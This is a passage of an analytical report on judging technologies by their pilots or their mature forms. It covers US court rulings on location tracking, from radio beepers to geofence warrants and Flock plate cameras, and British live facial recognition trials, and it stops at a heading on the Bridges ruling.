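# Judging a technology by its early use or by its mature form: surveillance, social media and frontier AI

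## What separates a pilot from a mature technology

People usually first meet a new technology in a small, restricted deployment, and laws and opinions often form around that version. The early judgement may no longer fit if the technology later spreads, improves, is put to other uses or is connected to other systems. Police tracking in the United States shows how much a technology can change. In the investigation that led to the Supreme Court case *United States v. Knotts* (1983), Minnesota officers arranged for a beeper, a small radio transmitter, to be placed inside a five-gallon drum of chloroform, and then followed the car carrying it. They lost the signal on the way and used a monitor in a helicopter to find it again about an hour later, at a cabin in Wisconsin.

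The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a very different tool, Google's Location History, which more than 500 million people had switched on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and Google kept everybody's logs in one central store. Police investigating a robbery in 2019 had no suspect. They drew a circle on a map around a credit union and obtained a warrant for data on every phone that had been inside the circle, which gave them a list of people to look at.

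A pilot is an early deployment limited in place, time, users or purpose, whether or not anyone officially calls it a trial. Nobody called the Minnesota beeper a trial, but officers used it in one investigation to follow one journey, and nothing in the court record suggests that they used it again after finding the cabin. The mature form is the technology after it has spread, its operators have improved it and linked it to other systems, and people have settled on its lasting uses.

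The practice of learning electronically where somebody has been grew from beepers to phone databases, though no engineer developed one into the other. For law, the practice is often more useful to follow than the individual technologies. Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, a textbook on technology and law, observes that most of what is called regulation of a technology is regulation of its use.

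Latent capability lies between the pilot and the mature form. It is what a system could do with feasible changes in tools, data, permissions, effort or scale, though nobody yet uses it that way. For example, Google received its first geofence warrant, which searches records by area, in 2016. The warrant required no new sensor because it sought records that Google already held for its users' benefit. The definition is limited to feasible changes because the term would otherwise cover anything someone might one day do with a computer, which is too broad to be useful.

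A latent capability can matter before anyone uses it, and even a suspected one can put people in danger. *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute, describes what happened when the World Food Programme, the United Nations' food-aid agency, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis firm with ties to the intelligence services. The agency held biometric data on aid recipients, but it wanted Palantir's help with logistics and said the firm never had access to the personal data. Although the software had gained no new function, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared for their safety because the Assad government might conclude that they were supplying data to American agencies.

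### Five kinds of growth

A technology can outgrow its pilot in at least five ways, and it often does so in several at once:

- It reaches more users or targets. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.
- It takes on new purposes. In an example that Kornweitz gives, a company installs a system to control entry to its grounds and later uses it to track attendance or check for face masks.
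- Its operators link it with other data, as when police gain access to an immigration agency's files.
- Its underlying ability improves. Older phone-mast records placed a phone in a sector of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles, while Location History could even estimate which floor of a building it was on.
- People drop out of the work. Officers had to drive after the chloroform, but nobody has to drive after a stored record.

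A system can take on more targets, serve new purposes or be linked to other data without any technical advance. A larger budget, a new instruction to staff or a data-sharing agreement between two agencies is enough. Engineers may truthfully tell an official that the system hasn't changed, even though its effect on the public has changed a great deal. Geofence warrants increased in this way, as more police forces learned that they could use them.

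Less human involvement is harder to classify, because it sometimes depends on better software and sometimes only on a manager's decision that staff no longer need to check each result. Either way, it tends to add to the growth in numbers. When tracking a car took both officers and helicopters, the police's limited supply of them restricted surveillance without any need for legislation. Automation can remove that limit without anyone having decided to lift it.

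### Function creep

Function creep is the spread of a system from the purpose people accepted it for to purposes that were not part of that decision. Scholars had used the term for years with little attempt to analyse it before Koops (2021) did so in *The concept of function creep*. Koops begins with the ordinary sense, the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes, and arrives at a stricter definition: "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

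In the stricter wording, a system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, so an entry gate that merely opens faster is not an example of function creep. The change has to be transformative, so that the system ends up doing something different in kind. It is also imperceptible, because each step looks like a small extension of the one before, and it is open to challenge because nobody noticed it and so nobody debated it. In Koops's analysis, someone who calls a change function creep is asserting that an apparently linear development is really non-linear, and demanding the debate that did not take place.

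The word is also pejorative, as Koops notes. Somebody who welcomes the new use will probably call it innovation, so the label alone doesn't show who is right. For example, a hospital that finds a second, life-saving use for old records has also expanded their purpose.

Kornweitz makes the more basic objection that definitions like Koops's treat repurposing as abnormal, when companies build face recognition and similar systems so that customers can repurpose them. On this view, people who speak of creep give the designers too much credit by implying that they controlled the system's uses in the first place. Kornweitz seems right that repurposing is ordinary, but the concept of creep still applies, because a new use can be predictable and still fall outside what anybody agreed to. If anything, predictability makes the original decision look worse, since those who accepted a system they knew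 to be reusable could have asked about its reuse.

The concept is harder to apply to technologies that never had a narrow purpose. A general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks and go into many different products, has no obvious original function to creep from. The people who release it may have agreed to almost any use of it, or to no particular use. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, counts diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the kinds of risk that societies have found harder to manage. For such systems, the other four kinds of growth are often easier to observe than a change of purpose.

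### The Collingridge dilemma

These differences matter mainly because people may not be able to wait and see what a technology becomes before deciding what to do about it. The standard reason for thinking so is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British historian of science, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires knowing about them while the technology can still be changed, which is seldom possible. The effects are hard to foresee when the technology is new and easy to change, and by the time they are clear, changing it is expensive and slow.

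*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the trouble with leaded petrol or air pollution. Today the problems are obvious, but cars are hard to change because so many other technologies have come to depend on them, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment. A pilot belongs to the early stage, which is the best time to intervene because change is still easy. But it is an awkward source of evidence, since most of the observations available then are about the pilot itself.

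Collingridge thought technology could still be controlled, but not by predicting its effects. He held that early decisions about technology are made under ignorance, because the people making them cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone put odds on them. They should therefore prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake would come to light quickly, do little damage in the meantime and cost little to reverse. In practice, Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, this meant keeping several technical options alive and favouring those with low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown. It also meant being wary of anything that combines long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. Collingridge's examples of such inflexible projects included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

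Croy objects that the remedy of keeping a technology correctable is meant for people who cannot predict its effects, yet it still requires some prediction. Correctability costs money, for monitoring and for spare options, and somebody has to decide how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee exhaust pollution, nobody could have priced a programme to monitor it. Collingridge's partial answer was that one can judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system alone, without knowing what will happen to it. Croy replies that flexibility is worth paying for only if the mistakes it guards against are likely to be serious, which cannot be judged from the system alone.

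Croy's argument is stronger on how much to spend. Collingridge's advice still gives some guidance on which option to prefer, since a planner with no idea what will go wrong can see that ten small plants are easier to abandon one by one than a single enormous one. Croy's conclusion is moderate. Complete ignorance is rare, and most technologies fall somewhere between it and knowledge that comes too late. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, because the electric car was only partly new. Croy would have developers include some correctable options among those they pursue, without insisting that every option be correctable.

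The late stage also varies more than the dilemma suggests. In July 2025, nine years after the first geofence warrant, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Google could end the practice for these records because it alone stored them. It could not end the practice everywhere, because other companies collect location data too, as Crocker (2026) points out in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data*.

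Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that states competing over AI adopt security measures that distort what regulators in different countries could learn from one another. If so, some of the ignorance in the early stage comes from policy, not just from the technology being new.

### Two opposite errors

Observers can go wrong by treating a pilot as the whole technology. Someone following the Minnesota case might have concluded that electronic tracking was a somewhat better way to follow a car. That was true of that beeper, but it would be a mistake to infer from one deployment what tracking in general would do. Because first impressions tend to stick, people may be slow to correct this mistake when later evidence appears.

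The opposite error is to treat an imagined mature form as certain. A latent capability is something a system could do, and it becomes part of the mature form only if it works outside the laboratory and somebody wants it, pays for it and gets permission. A forecast that leaves out these conditions can justify heavy restrictions or heavy investment based on a future that would never have happened.

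This second error can be hard to detect, whereas people who underrate a technology tend to find out. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle, with energy supply as the example. Planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and expand supply to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the forecast looks sound. Mistaken restrictions are hard to detect for a different reason. If a government bans a use that would never have caught on, no later event reveals that the ban was unnecessary.

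The two errors can also occur together. Someone may badly underestimate how many people will use a tool while overestimating how capable it will become, and so propose rules that are too loose on one count and too strict on the other. Calling an early judgement "too optimistic" or "too alarmist" is therefore not very informative. It is more helpful to ask the same questions about each case, whether it is a radio beeper, a social network or a technique for splicing genes.

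A verdict on an early view of a technology depends on both what people saw when they formed it and what they could have learned at the time from the design, documents or existing critics. It would be unfair to blame the car buyers of 1908 for missing what nobody could see, but it would be just as misleading to excuse a decision as ignorant when the relevant facts were available. The verdict also depends on what grew between the pilot and the mature technology. If only the number of targets rose, better technical forecasting would not have helped much, but tests might have detected a jump in underlying ability early.

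The company that builds a technology may not control how its use grows. Google built Location History, but police forces decided how often to request its contents, and Google later shut down the data store.

The last question is when the rules changed. A long delay is not by itself evidence of failure. Leenes warns against calling for new law in response to every novelty, since old doctrines of contract or liability are often adequate. The delay to measure runs from when growth became visible to when a court, a legislature or a company responded to it.

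## Location tracking in American law, from the radio beeper to linked cameras

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. To get one, they have to persuade a magistrate that they will probably find the evidence, and they have to describe where they intend to look. If what they do doesn't count as a search, the amendment doesn't apply, and they need neither a warrant nor a reason to suspect anyone. The legal argument about tracking has therefore mostly been about whether watching where somebody goes is a search.

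For decades, whether surveillance counted as a search depended on trespass. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line was not a search because the agents had not trespassed on the defendant's property. The Court gave up that view in *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a listening device on the outside of a public telephone booth. Since then, courts have asked whether officers intruded on an expectation of privacy that the person really held and that society accepts as reasonable.

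This test is hard to apply to new technology, because what people expect depends partly on what they are used to. Courts have made it more predictable by adding rules. People have no protected expectation of privacy in what they knowingly show to the public, such as a car on a road, or, under the third-party doctrine, in information they hand over to a business. The Supreme Court developed that doctrine in the 1970s in cases about cheques, deposit slips and the numbers people dialled on a landline. Fifty years later, the government still relied on it to argue for access to phone-location records.

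### The beeper and the dragnet

Knotts, whose Wisconsin cabin officers had found with the beeper, argued that if police needed no warrant for this kind of tracking, they could eventually watch any citizen twenty-four hours a day without a judge knowing. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim. Justice Rehnquist wrote that drivers on public roads show anyone who looks which way they are going and where they stop, and that officers following in a car could have seen everything the beeper revealed. All nine Justices agreed on the outcome, though four did not join Rehnquist's opinion.

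Rehnquist replied to the prediction of round-the-clock surveillance that the "reality hardly suggests abuse". If "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" did occur, he wrote, "there will be time enough then" to decide whether different constitutional principles might apply.

Later judges have sometimes read more into this sentence than it contains. The majority in *Chatrie* described it as saying that different principles "could well" apply to more sophisticated surveillance. The 1983 wording only postpones the question, without indicating how it should be answered. The condition it sets is also about police practice, not the device used. A more accurate beeper would probably not have met that condition, but ordinary beepers on thousands of cars might have.

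There is a good case that the Court was right to wait. A ruling on mass tracking in 1983 would have rested on guesses about how it would work. The Justices would probably have imagined police planting a great many transmitters, and could hardly have foreseen that people would buy and carry their own in the form of mobile phones. But waiting also had drawbacks, because the Court gave no test for recognising a dragnet and could return to the question only when somebody brought it a suitable case. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), it held that monitoring a beeper inside a private house was a search, but it did not take up prolonged tracking on public roads until 2012.

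### A rule written for later devices

In January 1992 federal agents sat in a car across the street from Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon and pointed a thermal imager at it for a few minutes. They suspected Kyllo of growing marijuana under high-intensity lamps. The imager showed that the garage roof and one side wall were hotter than the rest of the building. The agents used this reading, tips from informants and utility bills to get a warrant, and they found more than 100 plants. The device was crude and could not image through walls or windows, so it showed no people or activity inside.

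In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), five of the nine Justices held that the thermal-imaging scan of a house was a search. Justice Scalia conceded that the equipment was "relatively crude" but wrote that the rule had to take account of "more sophisticated systems" already in use or in development. As evidence, he cited in a footnote the website of a Justice Department programme, which listed a radar system and a handheld ultrasound device for seeing through walls, and a "radar flashlight" for detecting people behind interior walls.

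Under Scalia's rule, which names no device, officers conduct a search if they use sense-enhancing technology to learn anything about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by physically intruding, at least when the technology is not in general public use. He considered making legality depend on the level of detail a scan revealed, but decided that this would not work. A crude imager might reveal when somebody takes a nightly bath, while a much better one might detect only a light left on in a closet. Officers could not know before a scan what it would reveal, or therefore whether it was legal.

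Justice Stevens dissented, and Rehnquist, the author of the *Knotts* opinion, joined him. Stevens objected that the majority had decided the case on the potential of "yet-to-be-developed technology" when the agents had only measured heat on the outside of a building. Neighbours might have noticed the same heat from snow melting on the roof. He argued that it would be wiser to let legislators address such issues than to constrain them with premature constitutional rules.

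Stevens also argued that a rule written for unknown devices would fit them badly. He thought it was too broad because it would forbid a sensor that detected only deadly bacteria or a new explosive inside a house, and too narrow because it protected only homes, though a device might see into an office just as well. He called the exception for technology in general public use "somewhat perverse", since the threat to privacy would probably grow as intrusive equipment became easier to get. The imager's makers had already produced close to a thousand units, and anyone could rent one by telephone.

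That last objection is the strongest, because a technology becomes more of a threat as it spreads, and under the exception its spread could also remove the protection against it. Stevens's preference for legislators is harder to assess from this case. A legislature can write more detailed rules than a court and change them more easily, but nothing obliges it to act. If the Court had approved the imager because it was crude, police would have had to guess which upgrade would make it unlawful.

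Scalia could also write a rule that didn't depend on the details of future equipment, because the walls of a house are a fixed boundary however good sensors become. The Justices in *Knotts* were dealing with public roads, which have no such boundary. A court that wants to limit tracking there has to say how much is too much, which is difficult to do for a system that doesn't exist yet.

### Weeks of movements, and then everybody's

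The Court first faced the problem directly in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS device to a car and recorded its movements for 28 days. The Court decided the case on the old ground of trespass, because the officers had physically interfered with the car. But five Justices, in two opinions, also agreed that long-term tracking intruded on reasonable expectations of privacy. Justice Alito argued that before computers, following someone for weeks was so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably assume that nobody was recording every drive they took.

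*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this reasoning to phone companies' records of which masts a phone has connected to. Investigators had sought seven days of a robbery suspect's records from one carrier without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search and refused to apply the third-party doctrine. Phone companies log everybody, so police could trace the past movements of a person nobody had suspected at the time. With a GPS device, they had to choose in advance whom to follow. The Court left open whether police could have obtained fewer than seven days of records without a warrant.

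### Baltimore's aerial pilot

Baltimore's police tried to apply the same idea to a whole city, without using phones. In August 2016 news reports revealed that a contractor from Ohio, Persistent Surveillance Systems, had been secretly flying camera planes over the city for them for several months. The police stopped the flights after a public outcry. In December 2019 they announced a second attempt, a six-month pilot called Aerial Investigation Research. They held one public meeting before the pandemic and replaced the other two with a presentation streamed on Facebook. The city approved the contract on 1 April 2020, and a private foundation, Arnold Ventures, paid for it.

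*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit's federal appeals ruling on the programme, describes several planes circling the city and taking one picture a second, each covering about 32 square miles. The planes were to fly at least 40 hours a week and cover about 90 per cent of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day, weather permitting. The contract limited the flights to daylight and the resolution to one pixel per person or vehicle, although the technology required neither limit. At that resolution, people would appear only as blurred dots, even in an enlarged picture.

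Nobody was supposed to watch the pictures live except in an emergency. Police could ask for analysis after a murder or attempted murder, a shooting with injuries, an armed robbery or a carjacking. Between 15 and 25 of the contractor's analysts then traced people and vehicles backwards and forwards in time from the scene. They aimed to send a first briefing within 18 hours and a fuller report within 72. A report could cover where those people and vehicles had come from, where they went, whom the people met, and where the people they met had come from and went afterwards. The contract also provided for linking the pictures to the city's street cameras, gunshot detectors and number-plate readers.

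The police had told the city and the courts that the contractor would keep the images for no more than 45 days. The Policing Project, a New York University group that the police had enlisted to audit the programme, found that the contractor kept everything indefinitely for the first three months. It attributed this to technical problems and officers' unfamiliarity with the system. After that, whenever a request about an incident proved useful, the contractor kept the whole day's images, and there were enough requests that it kept the images from most days.

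The planes had taken about 6.7 million images over roughly 1,900 hours when they stopped flying on 31 October 2020. A new mayor who opposed the programme took office in December, and in early 2021 the police and the contractor deleted all but 14.2 per cent of the images, keeping those connected to some 200 cases. The city then ended the contract. A group of community activists had sued before the first flight, but a district judge refused to stop the programme and a panel of three appeal judges agreed. The full appeals court reversed that decision by 8 votes to 7 on 24 June 2021, nearly eight months after the last flight. It held that looking at the data was a search and that doing so without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The majority considered the case still live because the police held the remaining images.

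The district judge had thought that a system showing people as anonymous dots, and losing them each night, could follow them only for short periods. Chief Judge Gregory, for the majority, replied that people could be identified from their movements even if they were unrecognisable in the images, because most start and end their days at home and follow habitual routes in between. He cited a study of phone records in which four randomly chosen points were enough to single out 95 per cent of the phones' owners. Analysts could also follow a dot to a house and pick it up again the next morning, or use a plate reader to find a car they had lost. The records in *Jones* and *Carpenter* had gaps too, and the phone records in *Carpenter* were far less precise than a photograph.

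Judge Wilkinson, writing for the dissenters, thought the low resolution was a real limit on the surveillance. The Supreme Court had allowed aerial photographs that showed objects half an inch across, so he could not see why featureless dots on public streets should be unlawful. The planes could not follow anyone indoors, and analysts could not tell whether the person who came out of a building was the one who had gone in. Analysts needed hours to reconstruct a short journey, whereas phone records are cheap and easy to search. Wilkinson also defended running a pilot programme. Baltimore had 335 murders in 2020, and the city was testing the planes for six months with outside evaluators. For him, the only question was whether the programme "deserved a try". He objected that the majority had ruled on a record of fewer than a hundred pages, before anybody had established how the programme worked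 in practice.

The majority had the stronger argument about whether the dots could be linked to people. The audit described one investigation in which analysts monitored the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked the people who came and went. Another report covered a vehicle's movements over three days and listed eleven places where it stopped. The majority said it did not rely on the audit, which was not part of the trial record, and this lends some support to Wilkinson's complaint that the court decided too early. But the judges hardly needed to speculate about a future version, because the contract already named the police systems that could help identify the dots. Anyone who read the contract could have seen this before the first flight, though it would not have been apparent from a sample image alone.

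### Chatrie and the system that had already changed

The geofence warrant in *Chatrie* covered every phone within 150 metres of the robbed credit union during a one-hour period. Google returned anonymous data on 19 users. Officers picked nine of them and received two hours of each person's movements, inside and outside that radius. They then picked three and received their names. For some of the nine, the data showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

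The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026, by 6 votes to 3, that obtaining the data was a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five Justices. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have reached it by treating the records as Chatrie's own property. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was good enough back to the appeals court.

Kagan's argument relied heavily on how much the technology had improved since *Carpenter*. The phone company in that case had logged the suspect's location an average of 101 times a day, while Google commonly recorded a phone's location 720 times a day and far more precisely. When the Court decided *Carpenter*, she wrote, it "did not know what further technology was on the horizon". The government answered that police had looked at only two hours of data, and pointed out that the beeper in *Knotts* had also tracked a car for hours. Kagan replied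 that two hours is a weak limit when officers can choose, with hindsight, any two hours from stored data that covers everybody. She confined *Knotts* to rudimentary technology on public roads, whereas phones also go into houses.

Gorsuch thought this didn't explain why following a man digitally invades his privacy if an officer can follow him in person for two hours without a warrant. Kagan's answer depends on what the police could have looked at as well as what they did look at. She counted what this report calls the database's latent capability as part of the search. Her reasoning fits a stored archive better than it would a single device, because the archive already contains the other hours and the other people, and no engineer has to build anything to reach them.

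Justice Alito objected to the timing of the ruling. Google had already moved Location History off its servers, and everyone agreed that police could no longer use this procedure on it. In Alito's view, a ruling on this "now-obsolete" method had scarcely any continuing significance. He also thought Chatrie would lose anyway, because courts generally admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a warrant. Only Justice Thomas joined this part of the dissent. Justice Barrett, who also dissented, said she did not object to the Court's decision to hear the case.

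Alito was right about Google's system. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber had received geofence warrants too, but Google was the only company known to have responded to them. His objection still proves less than it seems to, because courts also face the Collingridge dilemma. A court that waits for evidence may find that the company has changed the product. If judges followed the *Knotts* approach of waiting and also accepted Alito's objection to ruling on obsolete systems, they would have very little time to decide anything. Kagan avoided the problem by writing about phone-location records in general, whichever company holds them. Alito recognised how far this reached, since he predicted that the decision would send "seismic waves" through the law.

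The length of the delay depends on where one starts counting. The Court ruled 43 years after *Knotts*, but for most of that time there were no geofence warrants for it to consider. Google received the first one in 2016. The growth became public in August 2021, when Google published figures showing a rise to more than 11,000 a year. Google made its own change about four years later, and the Court ruled nearly five years after the figures came out.

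### Number-plate cameras, one town at a time

Flock Safety, an American company, sells a system that tracks vehicles without relying on phones. Its roadside cameras photograph every passing vehicle, read the number plate and record the time and place. Towns have bought them one contract at a time, often for a modest local purpose such as finding stolen cars. In Kentucky, according to a commentary published by News From The States, Paducah has 32 of the cameras, and Vine Grove, a town of about 7,000 people, signed a ten-year deal for ten more plate readers and seven other cameras.

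A few cameras in a small town reveal little about anyone on their own, but Vine Grove's cameras send their records to a cloud database that agencies far outside Kentucky can search. An officer who enters a license plate gets back sightings from every participating place, so each new contract makes the search more useful to all the other participants. This happens without any improvement to Vine Grove's cameras or any further decision by the town's council.

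Police value the network because it lets an officer with a plate number find a stolen car or a suspect's vehicle after it has left the area, without calling other departments. Critics fear the same tracking ability. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) describes an Alabama case in which police used the cameras to track a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. It is harder to say how many cases police solve only because of the cameras, since a list of successful searches doesn't show which cases would have gone unsolved without them.

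Police have used the network for far more than finding stolen cars. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that police around the country had searched the network for immigration enforcement purposes. It found the searches in the logs of a single Illinois police department, whose cameras were among those searched. A resident of a town that bought cameras to deal with car theft might reasonably call this function creep, even if every officer involved had permission to search.

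Flock Safety says that towns keep control. Its *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* states that agencies own their data and set local policy, the standard retention period is 30 days, and the system keeps an audit trail of searches. It also argues that the cameras observe vehicles and not people, since a picture of a plate cannot show who was driving. These safeguards matter, but they address different problems. An audit trail helps people discover misuse afterwards. A retention limit restricts how far back an officer can search, but not how many cameras the search can cover. Local policy could restrict sharing if the council understands what it is deciding, and some places might want to require fresh approval for new uses.

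Some places have cancelled instead. Secure Justice, a campaign group critical of the cameras, keeps a public "Flock Termination Tracker". Totals for 2025 and 2026 differ because people count different things. A council may end a contract early, let it expire, switch the cameras off while it reviews them, or reject a proposal before buying any. Cancelling also protects residents less than it may appear to, because their cars still pass cameras in neighbouring towns.

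### How many cameras make a dragnet?

In January 2026, before *Chatrie*, the judge in *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, a federal case in Virginia, noted that courts had "almost uniformly" held that photographing license plates and looking through the stored pictures was not a Fourth Amendment search. He reached the same conclusion about Norfolk's network. He also noted that several federal judges had warned against extending such rulings indiscriminately as the number and capabilities of the cameras change. Rehnquist wrote something similar about beepers in 1983, but the later judges could already see the camera network growing.

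It is hard to tell from the numbers in the case where the change would come. According to Ban Flock Cameras, a campaign site, Norfolk had 176 cameras, which photographed one plaintiff's vehicle 475 times in four months and the other's 325 times. That is about four sightings a day for the first and just under three for the second, compared with 101 location points a day in *Carpenter*. The judge found that this was too little to reconstruct all of a person's movements. In *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*, Parsi (2026) criticises the ruling, and the plaintiffs said they would appeal.

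Flock Safety's *Federal Court Confirms License Plate Readers Are Constitutional* (2026) calls the decision a clear win for the technology "as it is responsibly deployed today" and, in a heading, a win "On These Facts". Both phrases leave room for a different ruling on a larger network.

*Chatrie* reopened the argument in June. Some legal scholars and opponents of the cameras told The Record, for *License plate cameras may be next target*, that the ruling could also affect plate readers. Flock Safety disagrees. Its *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* points out that the opinion never mentions plate readers and that Google's records followed people into their homes. The distinction is real, because Kagan's reasoning relied partly on phones going beyond public roads. But she also relied on the ability to look back at anybody's movements with almost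 no effort, and a shared plate database offers a version of that ability.

Lower courts have since split. Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026) reported one district court's ruling for the police in September. In October a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, ruled against them. She found that a deputy had looked up a car on the highway for no apparent reason except its California plate. The search returned a month of location data, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill threw out the evidence and called the system a form of "indiscriminate mass surveillance". TechRadar's *Flock cameras are approaching 'indiscriminate mass surveillance', judge rules* reports that she also used the phrase "dragnet-type law enforcement practice", which comes from *Knotts*. On her reading, the case raised the question that Rehnquist had left for later. Flock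 expects a higher court to overturn the decision, according to Constantin's *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (2026).

Cameras photographed the driver in the Oklahoma case about fifty times in a month, which is fewer than two sightings a day and less often than either of the Norfolk plaintiffs. If courts only counted location points, as the comparison of 720 with 101 might encourage them to, Hill's case would be the weaker one. But a test based on points per day would miss the geographical reach of the tracking in Hill's case and the fact that the search began with no suspicion of a crime.

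In November another federal judge, Bill Lewis in Alabama, refused to follow Hill. In the case of the man accused of taking a minor across state lines, he relied on the sentence from *Knotts* that a person driving on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another. Hill had written that if the cameras continued to spread, they could become like a fleet of drones hovering over a whole city. Sanders reports that Lewis found her reasoning unpersuasive and insisted that a court "must rule on the facts". Stevens had made much the same objection to Scalia in 2001. It has some force against Hill's forecast about the cameras, but less against the fifty sightings, which were a fact of the Oklahoma case.

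Observers disagree about how the courts will rule. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, reads the recent federal and state cases as a sign that using the cameras without a warrant is unconstitutional, while Reason's *Despite a Notable Victory in Oklahoma, Legal Challenges to Flock Cameras* (2026) describes such challenges as unlikely to succeed. An appeal in the Norfolk case would go to the Fourth Circuit, which split 8 to 7 over Baltimore's surveillance planes.

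## Live facial recognition in Britain, from trials to national use

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, so police cannot argue, as Flock Safety can about its cameras, that it records vehicles and not people. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force, first tried it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016. *England* (2026), an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, listed 14 forces in England and Wales that had used it. By then, Parliament had still not passed a law specifically about it.

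### From a face to a police stop

The software finds a face in the video and turns it into a template, a set of numbers describing its features. It compares this template with one for each picture on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. If a score reaches a threshold chosen by the police, the system alerts officers. Some forces set the threshold at 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. If there is no match, the system deletes the passer-by's template at once.

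A lower threshold catches more of the wanted people who walk past but produces more false alerts, which match a passer-by to somebody else's picture. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because each extra picture could be wrongly matched. Police forces choose the threshold and the length of the watchlist themselves. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* found nothing in law to direct them on the threshold.

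After an alert, an officer compares the two pictures, decides whether to approach the person and checks who it is. Police forces present this human decision as a safeguard, but it can fail. In February 2024 the system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. He was later one of the two claimants in the High Court case *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

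### Ten trials in London

Between 2016 and 2019 the Met ran ten trials with NEC software, at events such as the carnival and a Remembrance Sunday parade and in town centres such as Stratford and Romford. The trials were limited in place and time, but officers were looking for real suspects and made nine arrests. Passers-by had not agreed to take part. In Romford, police fined a man for disorderly behaviour after he tried to cover his face. On another occasion, five plain-clothes officers stopped a 14-year-old black schoolboy because of a false alert.

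Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex evaluated the trials independently and published their findings in 2019. They counted 42 alerts in the deployments they studied. Police considered 26 credible enough to act on, and identity checks confirmed eight as correct, or 19 per cent of the 42. Some of the other 34 were never verified, because officers dismissed them without checking anyone's identity or lost the person in the crowd. The Met replied that its system made a mistake only about once in every thousand faces.

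The figures for all ten trials show how both sides could be right. The cameras scanned about 18,260 faces. Officers spoke to 27 people because of alerts, of whom ten were people the police wanted and 17 had been misidentified. Those 17 mistakes were 63 per cent of the people officers spoke to but 0.09 per cent of the faces scanned, which is close to the Met's figure of one in a thousand.

Somebody deciding whether to walk down the street would want to know the second percentage, while an officer who has just received an alert needs something like the first. A system can easily do well on the second, because almost nobody in a crowd is on the watchlist. Even one that never sent an alert would have a perfect score. Neither percentage includes the wanted people the software missed, whom the Met could not count because it didn't know which of them had walked past.

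### Volunteers, real suspects and "show trials"

In 2025 the legal scholar Karen Yeung and a co-author compared the London trials with others in South Wales, Berlin and Nice. They examined whether each trial could produce reliable knowledge and whether the police had run it lawfully and ethically. They distinguished how well the software matches faces (functional performance) from whether it helps police do their job (operational effectiveness).

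The Berlin trial, at Südkreuz railway station in 2017 and 2018, was designed to test functional performance. In its first phase 312 volunteers supplied their pictures and carried transmitters, so the organisers could count the times a volunteer passed a camera without setting off an alert, as well as false alerts. The German interior ministry still misreported the results, announcing an accuracy of 80 per cent when the actual success rate had ranged from 12 to 65.8 per cent. In Nice, the organisers put eight volunteers on a watchlist during three days of the 2019 carnival, and the city's report called the trial a success.

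South Wales Police, like the Met, looked for real suspects in its trials. It ran 69 of them between 2017 and 2020, at football matches, concerts and a peaceful protest against the arms trade, and some of its watchlists included poor-quality pictures from social media. Such trials could have measured how well the technology helps the police, but neither force decided beforehand what would count as success, and both had many more officers standing by than on an ordinary day. Cardiff University researchers who evaluated the Welsh trials could not quantify any effect on crime.

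Yeung and her co-author worry that such tests may be little more than "show trials", public performances that make a controversial technology seem legitimate. Their best evidence is that in January 2020 the Met announced it would use live facial recognition permanently, without referring to the findings of the trials. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had concluded in a report commissioned by the Met that the system would make London safer, although nobody had measured how many suspects it missed. In the same month as the Met's announcement, the German government decided not to install the technology in stations for the time being.

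This doesn't prove that the Met had made up its mind beforehand, because inexperience could also explain a badly designed trial. The trials also gave critics evidence they would not otherwise have had, including the Essex findings. But if no result could have stopped the Met from adopting the system, it misled the public by calling these deployments trials.

### The Bridges ruling

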